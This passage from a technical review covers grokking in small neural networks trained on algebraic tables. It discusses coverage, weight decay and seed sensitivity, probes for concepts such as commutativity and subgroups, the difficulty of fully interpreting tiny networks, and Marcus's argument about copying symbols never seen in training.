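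| Table | Runs with a delayed rise | Median held-out accuracy | Runs above 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six binary digits, added without carrying | 6 | 1.000 | 6 |
| Addition modulo 64 | 6 | 0.949 | 3 |
| Pairs of numbers, each added modulo 8 | 6 | 0.941 | 2 |
| Symmetries of a 32-sided polygon | 6 | 0.870 | 1 |
| Pairs: one part added modulo 8, the other from a random Latin square | 4 | 0.231 | 1 |

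The polygon's symmetries form a non-abelian group, because a turn followed by a flip differs from the flip followed by the turn. It is not known whether the guarantee extends to such groups. The slightly lower median across six runs is weak evidence that they are harder to learn, though Power and colleagues also found that networks tended to need more examples when the order of an operation's inputs mattered. Networks have learned S5, which is also non-abelian, so non-abelian groups seem, at most, to require more data.

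Held-out accuracy can hide partial learning when it counts only complete answers. In one of the mixed tables, each symbol stands for a binary digit together with one of 32 labels. The digits add modulo 2, while the labels follow a random Latin square. The networks' median accuracy was 0.3% on the full answer, which is below chance, but 98% on the binary digit. They had recovered the part of the table that has a rule.

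Recovery varied between runs, and some networks found a different binary pattern from the one the researchers had designated. In one run on a related table, accuracy was 46% on the designated digit but 99% on another valid binary pattern. Gu and colleagues also applied a version of the causal test to recovered patterns. Removing the part of the last layer associated with a pattern changed the answers much more than removing random parts of the same size, so the patterns passed this test as well as the behavioural one.

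### Coverage, weight decay and luck

Whether a training run succeeds depends on more than the table. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) studied an 11,856-parameter transformer pretrained on a small amount of web text. The tasks were modular sums and products written as text, with moduli up to 10. Ootani counted a run as a success if its held-out accuracy ever reached 70%, and repeated most conditions with ten or more random seeds. The seed determines which examples the network trains on and in what order.

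One task was to compute a·b + c·d from four digits, modulo a fixed number, which gives 10,000 possible inputs. With modulus 7, the network began to succeed when trained on about 10% of these inputs, and with modulus 10, on between 20% and 40%. Changing the formula to (a + b)·(c + d) made little difference. With 2,000 training examples of the original formula, the network succeeded in all ten runs for modulus 8 but in only four for modulus 10. With 3,000, it succeeded in every run for both moduli.

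Gu and colleagues found the opposite, that larger moduli need less coverage, but their tables grow with the modulus. The inputs here are always the ten digits, so a larger modulus only means more answers to tell apart on the same grid. Even on a fixed grid, the pattern has exceptions. For a·b + c at 30% coverage, all ten runs failed with modulus 5 and all ten succeeded with modulus 6.

Such thresholds fit earlier theory. *Towards Understanding Grokking*, a 2022 paper by Ziming Liu and others, maps four training outcomes that depend partly on the amount of data: prompt generalisation, grokking, pure memorisation and learning nothing useful. The circuit-efficiency account also predicts a critical amount of data, above which the generalising circuit becomes more efficient than the memorising one. Mohamadi and colleagues proved in 2024 that certain networks that square their hidden-layer values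 generalise on modular addition if their parameters stay small enough. The networks of Gu and colleagues instead set negative hidden-layer values to zero.

Small parameters help only up to a point. Ootani trained the transformer on 80 of the 100 sums modulo 10 with different strengths of weight decay. The success rate was 20% without decay, 27% at a strength of 0.01 and 90% at 0.1. At 1.0 it fell to zero, and the best held-out accuracy averaged 2%. *Omnigrok* likewise reports that networks generalise only when their parameters are of intermediate size. However, a network could pass the 70% mark for success without doing anything like addition, because with 80 of the 100 cells visible, elimination leaves only about 1.4 candidates for a typical hidden cell.

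Rounding errors can decide whether a run succeeds. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers slightly affects the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. Ootani ran 300 seeds twice, once on a single processor thread and once on four, which changes only the order of the additions. For 49 of the 300 seeds, one run succeeded and the other failed. One seed fell from 80% accuracy to zero, and another rose from 25% to 100%. The total number of successes hardly changed, with 74 on one thread and 81 on four. Replacing the processor with a graphics card changed the outcome for 19 of 100 seeds, again with almost the same total.

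These flips make single runs poor evidence. Ootani describes three effects from the early experiments that further testing didn't support. One thread count seemed to lower the success rate from 95% to 55%, a graphics card seemed to lower it to 45%, and the network seemed unable to compute a·b + c·d modulo 10. The two hardware effects disappeared when the runs were repeated with more seeds. Ootani attributes the third effect to the seed as well, but the network had failed all ten runs at about 8% coverage and succeeded when it had more data. Repeating runs protects against chance results, but it would not have shown that the coverage was too low.

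It is unknown whether larger networks are equally sensitive to rounding. The results also come from a single architecture that chooses among very few possible answers. They still affect how to read the rest of this literature, because many of the best-known analyses, including the most detailed one of the Fourier algorithm, focus on a single trained network. Such an analysis can show what that network computes, but not how often training produces the same computation.

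### Dividing the task between two networks

Coverage also explains why dividing a task can help. To find 3·4 + 7·8 modulo 10, one can compute the two products, 2 and 6, and then add them to get 8. Ootani trained one network to multiply and another to add, with 80 examples each, and chained them. Ootani also trained a single network on 160 examples of the complete problem. The pair succeeded in all ten runs with weight decay at 0.1 and in four runs with weaker decay, while the single network failed in every run at both settings.

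The 160 complete problems cover only 1.6% of the 10,000 possible inputs, while 80 products cover 80% of the multiplication table and 80 sums cover 80% of the addition table. The two specialists also received intermediate answers as training targets, which could have explained their advantage. To test this, Ootani trained another single network to write out both products and their sum for the same 160 problems. It also failed in all ten runs, and got both products right on only 31% of new problems. So intermediate answers aren't enough when coverage is this low.

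Ootani concludes that the specialists succeed largely by memorising their small tables. In one run, the multiplier and adder together were right on 97% of problems whose final addition had been in the adder's training set, but on only 10% of the others. In another run the two figures were 98% and 99%, so that adder had learned to generalise. Memorisation probably isn't the whole explanation for the multipliers either. A multiplier that had only memorised its 80 training products would get both products right in about 64% of problems, but the pairs averaged 89%, so the multipliers must have got some unseen products right.

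The experiment shows more clearly that splitting the problem reduces the data needed than that it improves understanding. The researcher chose the split into products and a sum, so neither network had to discover that structure. The pair also has twice as many parameters as the single network, and the comparison doesn't correct for this. However, the single network succeeds at higher coverage, which suggests that the extra parameters matter less than the data.

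### Whether size is the obstacle

None of these failures shows that a network was too small for the rule. No learner of any size can recover a random Latin square from part of its table, and the 11,856-parameter transformer learned its hardest task once it had enough examples. Size matters more when a network has to learn other things as well as the rule.

A network may also have to learn exceptions to a rule. In English, for example, "jump" becomes "jumped" but "go" becomes "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a simple version of this problem. Each input is a long list of random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. Most labels follow a fixed linear rule, but a fraction ε are random, with +1 and −1 equally likely. The learner isn't told which labels are random, and it has to apply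 the rule to new inputs while also recalling the random labels it saw in training.

A linear classifier has enough parameters for the rule but can't do both jobs. If it recovered the rule exactly, it would get half the coin tosses wrong. Kernel machines, which correspond here to infinitely wide networks with fixed random features, have room for both. Their results depend on the strength μ₁ of a linear part, which carries the rule, and the strength μ⋆ of a nonlinear part, which stores the exceptions. When training minimises the squared error, a single kernel machine can recall every exception and learn the rule as well as any kernel of this kind can, provided that

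μ₁/μ⋆ = 1/√(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

With 10% exceptions the ratio is about 1.03, and with 20% it is about 0.83, so more exceptions call for a stronger nonlinear part. If the linear part is stronger than this, learning the rule as well as possible requires a penalty on large parameters, which causes the machine to fail to reproduce some of the exceptions.

In this model, the linear classifier could represent the rule by itself, so the extra parameters are for the exceptions. Exceptions also make the rule slower to learn. Halving the error eventually takes these machines four times as many examples, while the best possible method would need only twice as many. Gu and colleagues saw a related effect in trained networks, which tolerated a few altered entries in an addition table but began to fail when roughly 2 to 5% were wrong.

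How well a network can learn a rule while memorising exceptions also depends on the features it learns, not just its parameter count. Farné and colleagues trained image networks to tell cats from dogs while memorising random labels for 1,228 pictures of cars. They then froze each network's features and refitted its last layer with different penalties. For a four-layer network, the version that did best on new cats and dogs still recalled the label of every car. A two-layer network with about the same number of parameters had to give up some recall to do its best on them. The researchers don't claim that depth alone explains the difference.

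Training on other tasks can also keep a network from learning a rule. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text with examples of modular addition inserted. They used 100 arbitrary tokens as symbols, kept half of the 10,000 sums for testing, and varied how often the examples appeared across runs. Only the larger models grokked, and only when the sums were frequent. Networks with a few hundred thousand parameters learn modular addition when it is their only task, so even the smallest models probably had enough parameters for the algorithm.

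Huang and colleagues explain the failure with a simplified model in which each task consists of several features. A feature's usefulness is its task's frequency multiplied by the feature's strength, and a network with room for N features keeps the N most useful. Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and each has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on. The common task's first four features have a usefulness of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, while the rare task's best feature has a usefulness of 0.05. A network with room for four features therefore learns nothing about the rare task, however long it trains. A network with room for five also learns the rare task's best feature, because the common task's fifth feature has a usefulness of only 0.04.

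A small network can also forget a rare task between encounters during training. Huang and colleagues tested this in the simplified model by withholding the rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time, then presenting the missed examples in one large batch so that the total stayed the same. Narrow networks learned the task briefly after each batch and then forgot it, while wide ones retained enough to improve with later batches. Longer gaps also led to worse results in the language models, even with the same total number of examples.

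The researchers also looked for the cause of the forgetting in the language models, using a second inserted task that required comparing two tokens. They measured how much the updates from ordinary text overlapped with the direction that mattered for this task. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the overlap was close to zero. In the 20-million-parameter model, it averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch, so learning from ordinary text kept disturbing what the model had learned about the comparison task.

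Huang and colleagues present interference as a partial explanation of why larger models learn more, since size also affects what a model can represent and how efficiently it uses data. Their account suggests that a small model could learn the rare task if shown more examples of it, which may take fewer resources than building a larger model.

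## Whether the network holds concepts it was never taught

A network that learns an addition table is given only sums and their answers. It is never taught that order doesn't matter, that adding 0 changes nothing, or that the even numbers form a smaller group of their own. Kvinge and colleagues searched for these ideas, which mathematicians call commutativity, the identity element and subgroups, in networks trained only to predict the result of a group operation. They were interested in mathematical discovery, because if such a network learns more structure than its task requires, mathematicians could train one on an object they don't yet understand and then search it for ideas.

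### The groups and the networks

Kvinge and colleagues used 15 groups. Seven were cyclic groups, which are the integers under addition modulo 64, 67, 100, 256, 257, 508 or 512. Three were the groups of permutations of four, five and six objects. The other five were dihedral groups, which are the symmetries of regular polygons, here with 30 to 240 sides. D30, the group for a 30-sided polygon, has 60 elements, made up of 30 rotations and 30 reflections. Only the cyclic groups are abelian, so the tests for commutativity apply only to them.

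The researchers trained both multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) and transformers. An MLP receives a long list of zeros with two ones, which mark the first and second inputs, so it has separate parameters for 3 as a first input and 3 as a second input. A transformer reads three tokens, the two inputs and an equals sign, and predicts the answer from its activations at the equals sign. It uses the same embedding for 3 in both places, apart from a signal that marks the position. For the published plots, the researchers trained both kinds of network on 80% of the table.

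### Commutativity

Even a lookup table gives 2 + 4 and 4 + 2 the same answer, so Kvinge and colleagues compared how often a network's answers agree on mirrored questions like these (symmetric consistency) with how often they agree on different questions that merely have the same right answer, such as 2 + 4 and 3 + 3 modulo 5 (equal-value consistency). If answers to mirrored questions agree more often, something about the swap itself affects the network's answers.

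The researchers tracked symmetric consistency and equal-value consistency through training in five transformers that learned addition modulo 100. Both start high, because a barely trained network gives the same wrong answer to almost everything. Both then fall, but equal-value consistency falls much further and recovers later. By the end of training, both are close to 1. The researchers suggest that the network may have a separate mechanism for swapped inputs, which one could call a concept of commutativity.

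In a second test, they removed every sum that had a chosen element as an input from the training data. After training, they asked the network for sums with that element in both orders and counted how often the two answers matched. Agreement fell after the first epochs and never recovered, but it stayed above 1/100, the rate expected from two independent guesses among 100 answers. In a third test, they compared the network's activations by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Mirrored questions, such as a + b and b + a, had more similar activations than other questions with equal answers.

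Kvinge and colleagues regard each result as weak evidence by itself. They conclude that the tests together suggest that transformers and MLPs learn some notion of commutativity, though not a robust one.

The transformer's design could account for much of this. If its attention gives both inputs equal weight and the position signal is weak, the equals sign receives the sum of the two embeddings, which is the same in either order. Mirrored questions would then agree even in an untrained network, and even for an unseen element, because its random embedding is the same in both positions. Kvinge and colleagues point out that the design favours transformers here, but comparing mirrored questions with equal-value questions doesn't remove the advantage.

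An MLP lacks this advantage, so its consistency on mirrored questions should be practically the same as its consistency on equal-value questions in general throughout training. An MLP has separate parameters for its two inputs, so renaming the rows or the columns leaves its learning problem unchanged. Two sums with the same answer differ by an amount moved from one input to the other. For example, going from 2 + 4 to 3 + 3 moves 1, and going to 4 + 2 moves 2. Shifting all the row names or all the column names by a fixed number can turn any sum into any other without changing the amount moved. The chance that two such sums agree, averaged over random starts and random choices of training cells, can therefore depend only on that amount. Every amount is equally common, both among mirrored questions and among equal-value questions in general.

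A systematic gap therefore requires something that ties the two inputs together, such as the transformer's shared embeddings. Training may still widen the gap, since a table in which order doesn't matter rewards a network for ignoring position. Training the same transformer on an addition table with renamed rows and unchanged columns, where order does matter, could separate the two effects. If the transformer gave matching answers to mirrored questions just as often early in training, its design would be responsible for the gap. Kvinge and colleagues' published curves on commutativity all come from transformers, so they don't show whether an MLP departs from the expected result.

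The similarity of activations may also be a by-product of the algorithm. In the clock method, the network multiplies the cosines of the two inputs, and does the same with their sines. For 3 + 5 modulo 7 at frequency 1, the products are 0.20 and −0.42. They are the same for 5 + 3, because multiplication doesn't depend on order. For 0 + 1, which has the same answer, they are 0.62 and 0. A transformer using this method would therefore have more similar activations for mirrored questions than for other questions with the same answer, even without a separate part devoted to commutativity. The concept could reasonably be described as built into the calculation, but that is a weaker claim than the researchers' proposal of a distinct mechanism.

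The chance level of 1/100 for unseen elements is also too low if the network favours some answers. When a network gives answer c a fraction q(c) of the time, two unrelated answers agree with probability

q(1)² + q(2)² + … + q(100)²

If five favourite answers each occur 10% of the time and the rest are equally rare, two answers would match by chance about 5.3% of the time, more than five times the assumed rate. A better baseline would pair each answer with the answer to an unrelated question about the same unseen element. The sample is also small, because with 100 elements an unseen one has only 99 mirrored pairs. About one of these would match by chance even if no answer were favoured.

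### The identity element

Kvinge and colleagues looked for a point in training at which accuracy on questions involving the identity, such as 0 + 3, jumped ahead of accuracy on other questions. In all their experiments, the two rose together. No network could reliably combine the identity with an element held out of training.

We should expect the first result for addition, whatever the network has learned. If we add 1 to the name of every input in the addition table modulo 5, and 2 to the name of every answer, the fact 0 + 3 = 3 becomes 1 + 4 = 0, which is also true. The renamed table is the same as the original, but the old row for 0 is now the row for 1. A network with separate parameters for inputs and answers therefore learns the row for 0 no more easily, on average, than any other row. For MLPs, the same is true of every group. The argument fails for transformers on non-abelian groups,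 so the absence of a jump is more informative there.

The identity is special only because its row in the operation table repeats the column labels. To use this, a network would have to link 3 as an input to 3 as an answer, and nothing in its training shows that they are the same element. The test with held-out elements requires this link for an element whose input embedding has never been trained, so a network could fail it however well it handled 0 with familiar elements.

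Transformers do learn to recognise an identity element when the task connects the symbols. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained a four-layer transformer on sequences of facts from small groups, written with 16 tokens whose meanings they reshuffled for every sequence. The token "d" might be the identity in one sequence and something else in the next, so the network could not store facts about "d" in its embedding and had to work out its role from the earlier facts in the sequence. Within a sequence, each token also had the same meaning whether it appeared as an input or as an answer.

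Todd and colleagues then built test sequences that only a particular rule would solve. When an earlier fact revealed the identity and copying was impossible, the network was right 99% of the time after 50 facts and 100% after 100. When it had seen a fact only in the opposite order, it was right 98% and 99% of the time. It was right only about 60% of the time when it had to chain several facts by associativity.

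They also found out how the network handles swapped facts by taking the output of one attention head from a sequence that contained the swapped fact and inserting it into a sequence that didn't. This raised the probability of the right answer by 0.48 on average, and no other head had a strong effect. The same head copies exact repetitions. More than 97% of the time, it promotes whichever answer it attends to, even in groups where order matters and the copied answer is wrong. Its behaviour is closer to routine copying than to detecting when order can be ignored, though the network as a whole still reaches near-perfect accuracy.

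### Subgroups

Kvinge and colleagues first checked whether accuracy within a subgroup, such as the even numbers in addition modulo 100, exceeded overall accuracy during training. It did not for any group or network design. In MLPs this too follows from relabelling, because renaming the table's rows and columns can turn the subgroup's block into any of the equal-sized blocks that make up the rest of the table.

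The linear probes gave a positive result. The researchers trained a probe on the activations for pairs of inputs to tell whether both inputs belonged to a given subgroup. They did this for two subgroups of addition modulo 100, with 50 and 20 elements, for the rotations in D30 and D50, and for the alternating subgroup of S5, which consists of the 60 even permutations (those that an even number of swaps can produce).

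Raw accuracy is a poor measure in this test because a probe can score well by always outputting "no". If a subgroup contains half the elements, both inputs belong to it in only a quarter of all pairs, so such a probe is right 75% of the time. For the subgroup with 20 of 100 elements, it would be right 96% of the time. A random subset of the same size gives the same figures, so it is a good control. It also addresses a problem specific to MLPs, whose input identifies both elements so clearly that a probe could pick out any subset. Later layers mix the two inputs, and a random subset should become harder to pick out there unless keeping its members together helps the network with its task.

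Probes generally did much better on true subgroups than on random subsets, especially in later layers. But in some runs a network predicted the group operation accurately while the probe did little better than guessing. Transformers trained on S5 varied most. The probe could not detect the alternating subgroup in those that converged after 20 to 50 epochs, but it could in those that took more than 100. Kvinge and colleagues describe this as a trend they noticed and give no count of runs. They suspect that the cleaner solutions associated with grokking capture more algebraic structure. The late networks may also have had more training when they were probed, so a fair comparison would require training the early ones for equally long.

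Four of the five subgroups contain half of their group, which makes them easy for a network to separate by accident. For each, a rule gives 1 to the elements in the subgroup and −1 to the rest, and these values multiply when elements combine. Permutations get 1 if they are even and −1 if they are odd, and symmetries of a polygon get 1 for rotations and −1 for reflections. For addition modulo 100, the rule is the Fourier feature with frequency 50, which alternates between 1 and −1. The fifth subgroup, the 20 multiples of 5, consists of the numbers that frequency 20 places at angle zero. A network that calculates with Fourier features or group representations may therefore separate these subgroups without using them as groups.

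For S5, other researchers had already found the relevant parts. Chughtai and colleagues identified seven neurons out of 128 that dealt only with parity, meaning whether a permutation is even or odd. Stander and colleagues found at least two such neurons in every network they trained. One kind subtracts the second input's value from the first's and replaces a negative result with zero. A partner neuron subtracts the other way round, and a third kind might add the two values:

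| First input | Second input | First − second | Second − first | First + second | Result of composing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | 0 | 0 | 2 | even |
| even | odd | 2 | 0 | 0 | odd |
| odd | even | 0 | 2 | 0 | odd |
| odd | odd | 0 | 0 | 0 | even |

The two subtracting neurons are enough to find the parity of the result, since one of them is active exactly when the result is odd. But both are zero whenever the inputs have the same parity, so they cannot separate two even inputs from two odd ones, as the probe must. The adding neuron can, because it is active exactly when both inputs are even. Two networks could therefore be equally good at parity while the probe succeeds in one and fails in the other. The transformers that Kvinge and colleagues probed are deeper and may store parity differently, but their early-converging networks could well have computed it in a form the probe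 missed. Probing for the parity of the result would help settle this.

A network can learn parity long before it generalises. In the main network that Chughtai and colleagues studied, the representation that encodes parity appeared at around epoch 250, and the one that contributes most to the output appeared at around epoch 50,000. Parity consistently appeared early across 50 runs. However, all of these networks generalised late, so the results don't show what a network that generalised early would contain.

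### Whether the network uses what a probe can read

A random-subset control detects probes that succeed by memorising. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced the idea for networks trained on language, using artificial labels that only the probe itself could learn. *Refit the Probe* (2026) applied it to small networks trained on a parity task. Probes for the true labels were right at least 99.97% of the time, while probes for shuffled labels were within 0.2 percentage points of the 50% baseline.

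Passing this control shows that the information is in the activations, but later layers may not use it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes read properties such as the tense of a verb about equally well whether or not the network's task required them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies transformers that count objects in images. Probes could read the count from final-layer activations at the objects' positions, but those activations had no causal influence on the answer. Middle-layer activations at the same positions did influence the answer, although probes could read the count from them only weakly.

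Part of the problem is how researchers fit probes. According to *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), even directions in the activations that the network doesn't use correlate slightly with the label by chance, and a probe fitted without a penalty on its parameters tends to pick them up. The paper recommends choosing the penalty by testing how well changes along the probe's direction alter the network's output, rather than by the probe's accuracy. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the network changed the network's output far more often than deleting the same number that mattered only to the probe.

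Kvinge and colleagues did not intervene on their networks. An intervention for the alternating subgroup would take the activations for two even permutations, change the part that encodes the parity of one of them, and check whether the network becomes more likely to output an odd permutation. If the outputs did not change, the network would be encoding parity without using it, at least where the probe found it.

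Chughtai and colleagues did something similar by deleting components from their network's hidden layer. Removing the parity of the result raised the loss from almost nothing to 0.0009, so the network uses parity but hardly depends on it. At that loss, it still typically gives the right answer a probability of about 99.9%. Removing the other main component raised the loss to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 from guessing evenly among the 120 permutations.

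Deleting a component can also make a concept look less important than it is. *Refit the Probe* argues that removing a single direction does not test whether a network needs the information. In these networks, deleting the parity component leaves another copy of the information in place, because the other main component identifies the whole permutation and therefore its parity.

Interventions are most useful when a theory predicts their results. Stander and colleagues believed that a neuron in their S5 networks adds one number for each input, and that the two numbers cancel when the result falls into a particular coset. If so, flipping the signs of both numbers should leave accuracy intact, while flipping only one should destroy it. Across 128 networks, accuracy stayed at 100% in the first case and fell to 0% in the second. They also predicted that the networks would work at least as well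 if the hidden layer replaced negative values with their absolute values instead of zero, because each neuron would then produce a nonzero output whenever the two numbers didn't cancel. Accuracy was again 100%, and the loss fell. The rival theory of matrix multiplication gives no reason to expect this, so the experiment distinguishes between the two theories even though they make similar predictions for the scores.

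### How hard it is to understand a whole network

Kvinge and colleagues suggest probing as a relatively cheap way to learn about a network's solution without working out the whole algorithm. The alternative is expensive even for tiny networks, as ARC reported in January 2026 when it released AlgZoo. The networks it has studied longest read a sequence of numbers one at a time and then give the position of the second largest. At each step, the network updates a list h of hidden values using the next number x:

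new h = ReLU(A·h + B·x)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and A and B are grids of parameters. A third grid turns the final h into scores for the positions. With d hidden values and n numbers to read, the network has d + d² + nd parameters. ARC used networks with two hidden values for sequences of two numbers (10 parameters), four hidden values for sequences of three (32 parameters) and 16 hidden values for sequences of ten (432 parameters).

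ARC sets a strict standard for understanding. An explanation must let someone estimate the network's accuracy by reasoning from its parameters, without running it on examples. Each fact about the parameters that has to be checked adds to the explanation's total in bits. To count as full understanding, that total must not exceed the number of bits of selection that training applied to the network.

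The 10-parameter network meets this standard. With two numbers, the second largest is the smaller one, and the score difference is linear within each of a few wedge-shaped regions. ARC used the slopes in each region to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The explanation takes about 40 bits, which is plausibly no more than training had to supply. The researchers needed to use approximate symmetries for the 32-parameter network, which is right 98.5% of the time. They think they understand this network more or less fully, but are less sure.

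The 432-parameter network is right 95.3% of the time, and ARC could explain only part of it. Five of its 16 hidden values track quantities such as the largest number so far, or the largest when one recent number is left out. The researchers extended this idea to build a network by hand, with 22 hidden values and 99% accuracy. But they couldn't match most of the trained network's hidden values to those in the hand-built one, and they had no estimate of accuracy as good as testing the network on random examples.

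Close fits to individual parts of the network don't provide such an estimate. *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*, a comment on the release, gives a simple formula that accounts for 99.2% of the variation in four of the hidden values. The commenter calls this "far from a complete explanation", because it doesn't show how the parameters produce the pattern and leaves most of the network unexamined.

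Networks trained on groups are easier to understand in some respects. Stander and colleagues could run theirs on every possible input and draw on well-developed mathematics. They describe the result as complete reverse-engineering, though by a less demanding standard than ARC's. The difficulty of fully understanding a network matters most for negative findings. Researchers can show that a network uses parity with a good intervention, without explaining everything else it does. To show that it has no concept of the identity, they would have to rule out every form the concept could take, which comes much closer to understanding the whole network.

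### Which concepts to expect

Kvinge and colleagues offer rules of thumb for guessing which concepts a small network will capture. The main one is that the concept should simplify the solution for many examples. Commutativity applies to the whole addition table, but the identity element determines only 2n − 1 of the n² cells, or 199 of 10,000 when n is 100, so a network gains little from treating it separately.

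*In-Context Algebra* fits this pattern. Todd and colleagues found that the identity rule alone would answer 28.7% of the questions that copying could not solve, and their network learned it. But their task also used the same names for inputs and answers, so usefulness may not be the only reason the network learned the rule. Parity is harder to reconcile with the pattern. It halves the possible answers to every question about S5, yet the network that learned it could do almost as well without it. Ease of learning probably matters as well as usefulness.

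Another of their rules is that a concept should fit an existing method of analysis, because researchers may otherwise miss it even if the network has it. They could not think of a pattern in the activations that would correspond to the identity element, whereas a subgroup translates directly into labels for a probe. Because networks with identical settings differed so much, they also recommend training many networks, with different settings and random starts, and to keep training more after some have succeeded.

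The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that they knew what to look for. A probe needs labels, which someone studying an unfamiliar object would not have. S5 has about 10³⁵ subsets of 60 elements, and only one is a subgroup, so a random search would be hopeless.

Looking at a network's activations can reveal structure without labels. Stander and colleagues plotted one neuron's activations and saw that they were nearly constant on each coset of a 20-element subgroup. They then compared every neuron with all 156 subgroups of S5 and found that almost all the neurons followed the cosets of some subgroup. A researcher could notice similar clusters in a network trained on a new mathematical object, but would have no list of subgroups to match them to.

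## Applying a rule to symbols never seen in training

A network that has learned the rule that adding 0 returns the input should be able to apply it to any symbol, including one it never saw in training. The networks of Kvinge and colleagues could not do this reliably, which suggests that they had learned something narrower than the rule.

Copying is an especially strict test because every input has a different correct answer. A network that sorts numbers into odd and even can put a new number into one of two familiar categories, but a network that copies a new symbol must produce an output it never had to produce in training.

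### The argument from training space

The psychologist Gary Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, argued that the neural networks then popular as models of the mind could not learn such rules. Some of their designers hoped that trained connections would make rules and variables unnecessary in explanations of thought. His argument against them has four premises:

1. People can extend some rules to arbitrary new items.
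2. The networks learn by backpropagation, the standard way of computing the slope of the loss for each weight.
3. To extend those rules to arbitrary new items, the networks would have to generalise outside their training space.
4. They cannot do so.

Marcus accepts that weights for copying exist, but denies that these networks will learn them through training. He concludes that the networks cannot account for people's ability to apply a rule to new symbols.

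Each input here is a set of features, each with two possible values. An input lies inside the "training space" if each of its feature values occurred somewhere in training, even if the combination is new. A sum left out of training on an addition table usually lies inside this space, because both of its inputs occur in other sums, but an unseen symbol lies outside it.

Marcus bases the first premise partly on informal tests with adults and partly on an experiment with infants, which he describes in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. He and his colleagues played seven-month-old infants two minutes of three-word "sentences". Some infants heard the pattern ABA, as in "ga na ga", and others heard ABB. All then heard sentences made of entirely new words, and they attended longer to those that broke the pattern they had heard, such as "wo fe fe" after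 ABA. This suggests that they had learned the pattern as well as the words.

### Why a network fails to copy odd numbers

The same chapter illustrates the problem with four-digit binary numbers. In the examples, the inputs 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000 each give an identical output. Asked about 1111, most people answer 1111, but a trained network generally answers 1110, because the last digit was 0 in every example.

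In a larger version, Marcus used ten-digit binary numbers and networks with ten input units, ten hidden units and ten output units. A network trained on all 1,024 numbers learned to copy them. One trained only on the even numbers, which end in 0, still gave a final 0 when tested on odd numbers. Changing the learning rate, the order of the examples, or the number of hidden units or layers did not help.

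The cause lies in how training adjusts the weights. Hidden unit j receives the sum

sⱼ = w₁ⱼx₁ + w₂ⱼx₂ + … + w₁₀ⱼx₁₀ + bⱼ

where the x's are the input digits. A small change in wᵢⱼ changes sⱼ by xᵢ times as much, so

slope of the loss for wᵢⱼ = xᵢ · δⱼ

where the error term δⱼ is the rate at which the loss changes with sⱼ. If the last digit is 0 in every example, the slope is 0 for every weight that leaves the last input, however large the error. Those weights keep their random starting values. With weight decay they don't keep even those, because the decay is the only part of the update left. At a step size of 0.001 and a decay strength of 1, it takes 10,000 steps to shrink such a weight to less than a twenty-thousandth of its starting value. The network then practically ignores the last digit.

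The outputs pose a separate problem because each output unit's error term depends only on its own answer and target. Training nine units to copy therefore doesn't train the tenth to copy. The tenth has a target of 0 in every example, so training lowers its score. Suppose the score has fallen to −4 for even numbers and the untrained weights add 0.1 when the last digit is 1. The usual S-shaped output function turns −4 into 0.018 and −3.9 into 0.020, and both round to 0.

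The network's answer is consistent with everything it saw, and Marcus does not call it a mistake. His point is that people generalise differently.

### Shared weights, other embeddings and prior training

The network can copy odd numbers if it uses the same weight for every digit. The slope for this weight adds up contributions from all ten positions, so the first nine digits train the weight that also copies the tenth. This contradicts the fourth premise, because the network generalises outside its training space and still learns by backpropagation. Marcus discussed a similar design, in which a tiny network moves along the number and copies one digit at a time. He agreed that it works, but regarded it as an ordinary symbolic copy instruction built from network parts, which on this view succeeds because someone built the rule into it.

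Changing how the network represents symbols challenges the third premise instead. In *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) agree with Marcus about networks that have a separate input unit for each symbol or each two-valued property. But they point out that if every symbol is a list of random numbers, almost no input is ever zero, so every weight gets trained. A new symbol is then a new point within the training space, in Marcus's sense.

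In the same/different task, a network has to decide whether two symbols are identical. Researchers trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units on this task, representing each symbol as a list of ten numbers, and tested it on symbols that had not occurred in training. Accuracy rose above chance almost immediately and was nearly perfect after somewhat more than 1,000 examples. The network learned faster when the researchers first adjusted the symbols' numbers through training on unrelated properties, comparable to "is blue" or "has four sides".

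Geiger and colleagues also give weights that solve the task for any symbols at all. If each symbol is a pair of numbers, (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂), four hidden units compute

a₁ − b₁, a₂ − b₂, b₁ − a₁ and b₂ − a₂

and replace negative results with zero. The sum of the four is the total difference between the symbols, which is zero only if they are identical. For (0.3, 0.8) and (0.3, 0.5) it is 0.3. A trained network may use different weights, but the example shows that a general test for sameness needs no special symbolic parts.

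In another experiment, a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, had to learn the pattern ABA. It was trained on all 380 such sequences that can be made from 20 symbols, and on none that broke the pattern. An output layer with one unit per symbol could not have produced a new symbol, so the researchers had the network output a list of numbers and took the nearest symbol as its answer. The network learned to follow a new symbol with a different one and then return to the first, but this took tens of thousands of training examples, counting repetitions.

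Marcus had already objected that such outputs can be ambiguous when a question has several correct answers. For example, units 1 and 2 might stand for Arthur, 3 and 4 for Victoria, 1 and 3 for Penny, and 2 and 4 for Mike. Switching on all four could then mean either Arthur and Victoria or Penny and Mike. This matters for questions such as "who are Penny's children?", but not for copying, which has only one right answer.

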